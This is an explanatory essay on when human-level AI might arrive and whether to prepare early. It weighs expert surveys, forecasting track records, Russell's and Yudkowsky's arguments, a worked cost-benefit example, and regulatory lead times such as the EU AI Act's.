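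Experts don't divide their worries neatly into present and distant. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose the three types of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

### Testing the distraction claim

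Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

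Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If attention to one danger reduced concern about others, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

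| Rating of immediate harms | Change in earlier experiment | Change in third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values are corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers conventionally treat a result below 0.05 as unlikely to be chance. Only the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact suggests distraction. It narrowly misses that threshold, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Judging by the uncorrected p-value from that experiment, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points looks unlikely. In every group, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

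This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but the finding is narrower than the paper's title implies. Participants read the headlines once and rated each harm separately, so they could rate every harm as serious without choosing between them. The investigators in the imaginary data-protection office do have to choose, because time they spend on one case is not available for others. Participants also came from Prolific, whose volunteers differed from a census-matched sample on most of the AIMS questions. The critics were complaining mainly about editors, funders and governments, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

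Campaigners against human extinction from AI may have their own reason to talk about the present. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that concern rises when messages focus on nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

### From distance to motive

Some people still argue that superhuman AI is far off. In January 2026, a commenter on the online essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objected that, by default, we should not expect superintelligence soon. Ng told an interviewer in February that AGI, which he defines as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, is decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to be slow and take decades, make the most developed recent case that there will be time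 to adapt.

Ng now expects a much shorter wait than the hundreds or thousands of years he once spoke of, although the two estimates are for different events, since an AI could match people without turning evil. His advice has stayed much the same, but his reasons have changed. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and the heads of both companies called for slower development. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that Ng dismissed fears of extinction and blamed a "wave of PR", which he suspected was meant to win publicity and shape regulation. He had made the same case to a US Senate forum in 2023, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026).

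Ng also said that the industry should work on "practical engineering problems", including cybersecurity. In 2015 he did not know how anyone could work productively on dangerous AI. Companies now have powerful systems to test, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that nobody can do anything useful yet. Ng no longer seems to make that claim about AI risks in general.

Other prominent sceptics that month had similar grounds. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and accused AI leaders of "ulterior reasons" for frightening people. *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*, from Asianet Newsable, covers several more sceptics. The investor Steve Eisman said that AI companies have little protection from competitors and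 are trying to "manufacture a crisis" to bring in regulation that will shield them. Mark Zuckerberg thought that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. President Trump called concerns about AI "a hoax" and opposed anything that might slow the United States in its race with China. In that account, none of them argued that the danger was too far off to matter.

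Among these public figures, distrust of the people giving the warnings has largely replaced distance as the stated reason for dismissing the subject, although a handful of quotations cannot show why the wider public dismisses it. A forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence sooner should persuade someone who thinks the subject is too distant, but someone who thinks the forecasters are selling something may see it as more selling. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, share the distrust but still think it dangerous to dismiss the warnings, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

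Concern about competition with China is especially hard to reconcile with the older argument that powerful AI is too distant to matter. If it were as distant as overpopulation on Mars, a delay of a year or two would hardly matter to either country. People who say the United States must not pause usually believe that something valuable can be achieved soon, even if they don't expect it to exceed human intelligence.

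## The view that preparation should start even if it is distant

In Etzioni's poll, Stuart Russell put superintelligence more than 25 years away, yet he thought people should already be preparing for it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he replied to Ng that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long it will take to solve.

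Russell also thought overpopulation on Mars was the wrong comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He compared AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the danger is far-fetched, but it doesn't show that anyone knew how to start preparing for it, which was Ng's main doubt.

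### Russell's comparisons

Russell argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody can say in advance how long a defence will take to build. The same reasoning applies to any problem whose solution is of unknown difficulty. But Mehta and Stahl (2022) explain that astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to predict how likely it is to hit Earth years ahead. There is no comparable calculation for AI, and forecasters' dates for it differ by decades. Engineers also know roughly what to do about an asteroid. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

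Real planetary defence resembles the AI case more closely than Russell's imaginary asteroid does. Astronomers know of no sizeable asteroid on course to hit Earth, and in 2013 the head of NASA told Congress that impacts were not something to "worry about in the near term" (quoted in Marks, 2015). The National Academies' *Planetary Defense* (2023) nevertheless calls a defence system crucial, starting with the ability to detect objects that could hit Earth. Governments pay for this work without knowing when an impact will happen because they could not build the telescopes and spacecraft in the last few months before one.

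Russell's comparison with aliens first appeared in 2014 in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether humanity would just offer to leave the lights on if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens in *Human Compatible* email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

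The comparison works well in that both the aliens and the AI would be more intelligent than people, with unknown intentions and an uncertain arrival date. But the aliens are coming whatever anyone does, whereas people are building AI and could build it differently or stop, which gives them more ways to prepare. The aliens have also told everyone that they are coming. Someone who doubts that AI will ever exceed human intelligence is more like a person who suspects the email is a hoax, and might still want some preparation, but less of it.

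Russell's example from nuclear physics is real. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed the large-scale release of atomic energy as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was thinking about this remark while walking through London when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. Historians date the idea to the day after Rutherford spoke. An expert's confidence that something cannot be done is therefore weak evidence that it is far off.

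However, Szilard had no way to carry out his idea. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Otto Hahn did not discover fission, the process the idea needed, until December 1938. The first bombs followed in 1945, after an American project that at its peak employed one in every thousand people in the country. So even this famous overnight reversal left twelve years to prepare, though very few people knew it. The example is also selective, because people remember that Rutherford was wrong but forget the experts who correctly dismissed inventions that never worked.

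### No agreed warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a plan to start preparing when there are clear signs that AI is close will fail, because people will never agree on the signs. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He attributes the difference to people looking to one another to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are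 false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no shared signal that makes it acceptable to be alarmed.

Yudkowsky also argued that even insiders recognise the signs late. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one in 1942. Yudkowsky wrote that when people can't yet see how to do something, it feels equally distant whether it is fifty years away or two.

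Events since 2017 mostly support his view of the signs. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* observes that machines have now reached several milestones people once proposed as signs, such as winning at Go, without convincing people in general that AGI is close. Even an unmistakable scientific advance may not be enough. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the discovery of fission prompted relatively little moral reflection in 1939, although people had been talking about atomic energy for forty years.

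But people sometimes act without agreeing on a date. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people, including Russell, signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Russell told TIME that the letter had helped make governments receptive to warnings about safety. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument, but he underestimated how much governments would do while the argument continued.

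An organisation can also decide for itself what should trigger its preparations. A ministry could commit today, without anyone else's agreement, to starting a research programme as soon as AI can complete month-long software projects 80% of the time. The threshold would have to leave enough lead time, and the ministry would have to keep its word. Yudkowsky had reason to doubt such commitments, because in MIRI's early days people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" when the time came. He suggested that anyone postponing work on AI safety should spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they can devise, and publish it.

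### The reasoning as a rule

The case for starting early comes down to a comparison. Start now if

P × H > C

where P is the chance that AI exceeds human intelligence before preparation is finished, H is the harm that early work would avert in that case, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of later.

Take Ruth, an invented official in 2026. She gives an 80% chance that AI will ever exceed human intelligence and, if it does, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. These probabilities are close to those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Preparation takes 13 years, so work that begins today ends in 2039. The chance that AI gets there first is

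0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

If Ruth waits until the need is certain, she therefore has about a 20% chance of being caught unprepared by 2039. If the rest of her forecast also follows the panel's, her median date is much later, in about 2057. A colleague who looked only at that date would conclude that the office had 31 years to do a 13-year job, and so had 18 years to spare.

The 20% risk is a minimum, because waiting for certainty can also fail if AI arrives after 2039. If AI arrives in 2050 and the need becomes certain only in 2045, five years are left for a 13-year job. Starting today doesn't remove the 20% risk, but if AI arrives in 2035, Ruth will have done nine years of work instead of none. H is the harm that this partial preparation averts.

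An early start also helps if AI arrives a little after 2039. Suppose Ruth delays for five years and finishes in 2044. If her conditional probability rises evenly from 25% in 2039 to 50% in 2050, it is about 36% by 2044, and the chance that AI arrives before she has finished goes up from 20% to

0.8 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29

With P at 0.20, Ruth should start now under the rule if the harm that early work would avert is more than five times what the work costs. She has to put both on the same scale, which is hard when the cost is a research budget and the harm is a catastrophe.

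Economists usually count future harms for less than present ones, and this can change the answer. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm *t* years away keeps e^(−0.05*t*) of its weight:

- 24 years away, in 2050: e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30, or 30%
- 50 years away, in 2076: e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

At that rate, one death now counts for as much as twelve in 2076. Many philosophers reject this because they think a death matters equally whenever it happens. One better reason for some discount is that a different catastrophe or unforeseen event may ruin long-term preparations before anyone needs them, a possibility that *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) includes in its analysis.

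Discounting affects Ruth's decision less than those percentages suggest. Her 20% chance covers the years up to 2039, and a harm 13 years away keeps 52% of its weight. Even if all the harm fell in that last year, early work would need to avert harm worth about ten times its cost, instead of five times. A high discount rate is a good reason to ignore the median date of 2057, but the case for starting now depends on the chance of a much earlier date.

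### How long a law takes

Thirteen years may not be a long time to prepare, because regulation can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its main duties concern "high-risk" AI and were at first due from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, more than seven years after it.

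This law covered fairly familiar uses of AI, and the legislature wanted to pass it. If the EU proposed a law on superhuman AI this month and took equally long, companies would have to comply between mid-2033 and early 2034. If legislators did not yet know what to require, research would have to come first. A treaty with China or the United States would probably take even longer.

The same law also shows that lead times can shrink. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission's proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules, which took effect in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. They could move quickly partly because they already had a draft law to amend, so the 2021 proposal was useful even though its drafters had not anticipated the technology and had been wrong about what the law would need to cover.

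### Whether early work is useful

Ng doubted that anyone could do productive work so far ahead, and some people who take AI risk very seriously partly agree. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people see a threat less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find out that they studied the wrong kind of system, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

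Ord still favoured early work, but of a different kind from the technical research that Ng had in mind. Training researchers, raising money and gaining political influence hold their value much better, because people can redirect them once they know what the problem is. Early work can also attract more workers, which Ord thought could plausibly make it worth ten times as much. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though he was unsure how many years this adds.

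Cotton-Barratt identified a reason to do technical research early as well. If AI arrives late, many people will have had decades to work on safety, so one more researcher today adds little. If it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. He compared the value of work aimed at AI within 20 years with that of work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, using median estimates from small groups of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they judged today's work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. In his model, each extra unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total, so the ratio is

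0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On these figures, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though late arrival is much more likely. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that work today mainly attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about 50% more valuable. His colleagues' estimates also varied widely. Using the lowest estimate for each quantity lowers the first ratio from about 3 to about 0.1, and using the highest raises it to about 150. The model shows why an unlikely early date can deserve attention, but its inputs are too uncertain to show how much.

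Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that some efforts achieve more if AI arrives late, because people have time to gather more resources and understand the problem better. For work on preventing an AI takeover, it still places the best opportunities in cases where AI is two to ten years away.

Szilard is the usual example of someone who prepared early, and his record is mixed. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who found that he patented the chain reaction in secret in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military, but the patent did neither. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. Szilard probably slowed the German bomb project, which was far behind for other reasons. His warning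 to President Roosevelt in 1939, sent with Albert Einstein, led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American project to speed up later.

That acceleration is evidence that work can be effective even when it starts late. According to Ord, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it made a major commitment as in the three years before. A sufficiently frightened government can greatly shorten a lead time. But making nuclear weapons safe to have in the world is a different task from building them, and the scientists' efforts to control them did not speed up in the same way.

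### The cost of a false alarm

If people raise the alarm and nothing happens, others may not listen the next time. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this is likely even when the warning is reasonable. Someone may correctly give AI a 1% chance of arriving soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back with better knowledge and think the chance was practically zero, and those who spent twenty years on the problem will seem to have wasted that time. If the warnings were loud and confident, it may then be harder to get attention for a later and more likely arrival.

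A false alarm can be added to the rule as a further cost. If F is the credibility that Ruth's office loses when AI has not arrived by 2039, which on her figures is 80% likely, she should start now if

0.2 × H > C + 0.8 × F

F depends largely on what Ruth tells people. If she announces that AI is coming by 2039, she will probably turn out to be wrong, but if she announces a 20% chance, the absence of such AI in 2040 will be no evidence that she made a mistake. The coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that journalists may drop the probability and keep the date. But much preparation needs no public alarm. Ruth can fund research and draft a law without telling anyone that disaster is near, just as a city can build flood defences without predicting a flood next spring.

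### Very small probabilities

If H is large enough, the rule justifies starting even when P is almost zero. This weakness is not specific to AI. Boslough (2016) writes that cost-benefit analysis justifies spending on planetary defence against asteroids, but begins to break down for highly improbable events that could end humanity, since one could argue that the human race is of infinite value to itself. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite. The rule would then justify any expense to prevent extinction by AI or by any other imaginable cause, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

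Etzioni made a similar criticism when he compared worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the comparison applies only if the probability is tiny. Physicists had the same argument about the nuclear chain reaction. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote.

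Ruth's 20% isn't remote either, but it is only the chance that AI arrives by 2039. Whether early work averts a catastrophe also depends on how likely AI is to cause one and on how much the work would help. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and thinks early work would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, the chance that the work makes the difference is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. For a danger to billions of people, that could still be worth a great deal of money. It is also small enough for the answer to depend heavily on the last two numbers, and there is much less evidence for those than for the date. A sensible safeguard is to give H a finite value and to ask whether the same money would do more against another danger.

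### When waiting would be correct

The rule favours waiting under some ordinary assumptions. The table starts from Ruth's figures and changes one thing at a time. "Harm" means the harm the work would avert if it were as effective as later work.

| Assumption | How many times the extra cost the harm must be |
|---|---|
| Ruth's original figures | 5 |
| 5% discount rate, with all the harm in 2039 | About 10 |
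| 10% chance that AI ever exceeds human intelligence, instead of 80% | 40 |
| A false alarm costs ten times as much as the extra work | 45 |
| Early work is a tenth as effective as later work | 50 |
| Preparation takes two years, with a 1% chance of arrival in that time | 100 |
| Early work achieves nothing | Waiting is always correct |

Someone could reasonably wait to prepare if they mainly worry about a difficult few years in the labour market and think governments could respond within two years. Someone worried about extinction would find even a factor of 100 easy to exceed, unless they shared Ng's belief that early work achieves nothing. The expected date matters less to the difference between these two people than the lead time and the usefulness of early work.

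A short wait is also easier to defend than waiting for certainty. On Ruth's figures, a one-year delay raises the chance that AI arrives before she is ready from 20% to about 22%. The delay is worth it if she expects to learn enough in that year to make the work much cheaper or more effective. But she could make the same calculation next year and delay again, as MIRI's would-be donors did, so she should decide now what she expects to learn and what she will do if she has not learned it.

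## How reliable forecasts of human-level AI have been

Some predictions of human-level AI are now old enough to check. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In the same year as Simon, I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He was wrong too, though less badly than Simon, because "more probable than not" can leave almost a 50% chance that nobody would. The window Vinge predicted, 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

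Famous failures like Simon's are a poor sample of past forecasts, because people remember and repeat bold predictions more than dull ones. In a rarely quoted poll from the 1970s, the computer scientist Donald Michie found that most researchers in his field correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

### Scoring the public's forecast of 2018

The pooled forecasts of Americans in the 2018 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. The survey defined the term by machines' performance on almost all economically relevant tasks, compared with the median human at each. The only example task given to respondents was asking subtle common-sense questions like those a travel agent would ask.

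For work done at a screen, matching the median human is a lower standard than it sounds, because the median human may never have done the job. Most adults cannot write software or translate Hungarian at all. The travel agent's questions are easy for a chatbot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish, but the median human would fail those too.

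The definition of high-level machine intelligence does not exclude physical work, which makes up a large part of what people are paid to do. The median human can clean a hotel bathroom, load a van or help an elderly person out of a chair, and in the summer of 2026 Brooks knew of no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one task of that last kind. The fairest verdict is therefore that high-level machine intelligence has not arrived. Someone could dispute this by counting tasks from a list with more entries for office work, or by reading "almost all" loosely. A scorer also has to decide whether a machine is "able" to do a task if it usually succeeds but sometimes fails in ways no person would.

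Even a clear "no" at the end of 2026 would not show that the public was wrong, because a 50% forecast allows for either result. Suppose one person gave the event a 50% chance by then and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 90%, so the result favours the second by

0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

or less than two to one. The quarter of respondents who put the chance at 70% or more by 2028 were taking a bigger risk. If there is still no such machine at the end of that year, the same sum favours the cautious forecaster over them by at least three to one.

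### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with some fifty years apart. The most common predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, making up 21 of the 62 labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been set about as far ahead as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no more skill than anyone else.

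There are two reasons to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be unreliable. Experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, but a person who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. People are also far better at estimating how long a large amount of known work will take, as a project manager does, than at estimating when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century, even though that problem, unlike human-level AI, is precisely defined.

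The theory is sensible, but the comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset has no column for whether a person is an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks and Good were each counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

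| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups in the table, people who work on AGI expect it soonest. This may be because they understand it best, or because people who think it is a century away choose other careers. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and some of the groups are very small.

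The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed. A prediction made in 1990 could be on the list of failures in 2012 only if it named a year within about two decades, so that list was bound to consist mostly of short-range predictions.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned up the data by removing duplicates and the results of group surveys, among other things, which left 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 all gave less than the median wait of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of that is

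(½)⁶ ≈ 1.6%

so the early prophets probably were unusually hopeful. Predictions made before and after 2000 otherwise looked much alike in how far ahead they reached.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. Overall, the survey dates were around a decade later. This would be expected if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. Readers who learn about AI from books and interviews will therefore tend to see earlier dates than if they asked researchers at random.

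According to a popular theory, people predict that AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 (22%) placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict much shorter waits than younger people, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

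### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection because the people running them choose whom to ask. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, experts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, under the poll's fairly lenient definition. Katja Grace has since led four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. These used a much stricter definition, which required AI to be able to do every task.

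| When the researchers answered | Respondents | 50% chance of machines doing every task | Years ahead | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The newest survey results came out in September 2026, when the answers were already more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its list.

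Every revision has moved the forecast date for "every task" earlier, which casts doubt on the previous forecasts. Forecasters who respond properly to news should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because if they expect to move it earlier next year, they already have a reason to move it now. Four surveys are too few to show that researchers habitually forecast too late, or to predict that the date will keep moving earlier. But the revisions are consistent with researchers reacting too slowly to the evidence, or being surprised repeatedly by the same few years of progress.

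### Every task or every occupation

The last column of the table is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. A consistent person would give both milestones nearly the same date. But the dates in the 2024 survey are 56 years apart, and the gap was wider in every earlier survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says the reason the two questions drew different answers is unknown, but it describes differences between them that could matter. People who received the occupations question first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, before estimating when all occupations would be. Someone who had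 just given 2100 for judges or midwives could hardly then give 2050 for every occupation. People who received the tasks question were not first asked to think of such an occupation, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Zvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, not what anyone would adopt, but survey respondents often misread instructions.

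The method of calculation may widen the gap. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for specific years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers. In 2023 the date for every occupation was 93 years away, so for many respondents it depended on how the curve continued beyond the last year they had considered. At that distance, a small change in an answer can move the result by decades.

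Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, and the other half were given a year and asked for the probability. The form of the question also makes a large difference. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Both groups were asked about the same event in the same month, and respondents were assigned to them at random.

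AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines researchers' 2023 answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a median of 2073, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also finds that the earlier date, 2047 for tasks, has had far more publicity. The combined forecast gives a fairer picture than 2047 alone of how unsettled researchers' opinions are, though averaging two contradictory answers doesn't add knowledge.

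### Milestones that came early and late

The same surveys asked about smaller achievements, some of which have now happened. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked 32 of them in 2023. By his count, the experts surveyed in 2016 had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which is what an unbiased forecaster should expect. They had even given 2023 as the year AI would write a good secondary-school history essay.

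The experts surveyed in 2022 did much worse on the same questions. Nine of the milestones had happened by the time Alexander checked, all sooner than the experts expected. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. They also expected that it would take until 2027 for a program to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although one had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

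Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a difficult problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had repeated the same number, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck, because milestones that sounded seven years away happened to be seven years away.

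Expert forecasts erred in opposite directions for mathematics and physical skills. In 2016 the experts expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, and in 2022 the forecast was 2037. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 to show what its AI can do. If mathematicians confirm that even a few of the results are worthy of a top journal, the 2016 forecast was about forty years too late. The 2016 experts also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had done neither when Alexander checked.

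He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which experts in 2022 expected the milestones to be reached and the actual order. That is a serious problem for anyone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive by imagining which abilities will come last.

### Superforecasters and the expert panel

Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. Their long-range dates for AI have shifted as much as other forecasters'. In a 2022 tournament, they gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, with a median date of 2047 if it does. Together, these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, roughly double the 2022 figure, though the two questions differ.

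The panel's experts gave the same 80% and a median of 2050. Both dates use the panel's definition of AGI, which counts only non-physical work. They are hard to reconcile with Grace's latest survey, whose respondents expected an AI that can do every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, by 2042. A machine that met this harder standard would also meet the panel's, so one person couldn't consistently hold both views. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, which may partly explain why its forecasts differ from the survey's.

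The panel also asks when most of its members will *agree* that AGI exists, and that agreement could come years after AGI arrives. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that a majority of researchers may be slow to agree.

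The panel also forecast what percentage of its members will say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario of AI progress fits best. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally described the result, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, as did Gizmodo and others. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, showed that this description didn't match the question.

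The difference is larger than it sounds. Take an expert who thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, her best estimate of the vote is

0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 35%

So an expert with the same view of the panel who answers 23% must have a much lower probability in mind. Working backwards,

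(0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.85 − 0.20) ≈ 5%

Probably few respondents did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people likely gave a probability and others a share of the vote, and nobody can tell which answers are which.

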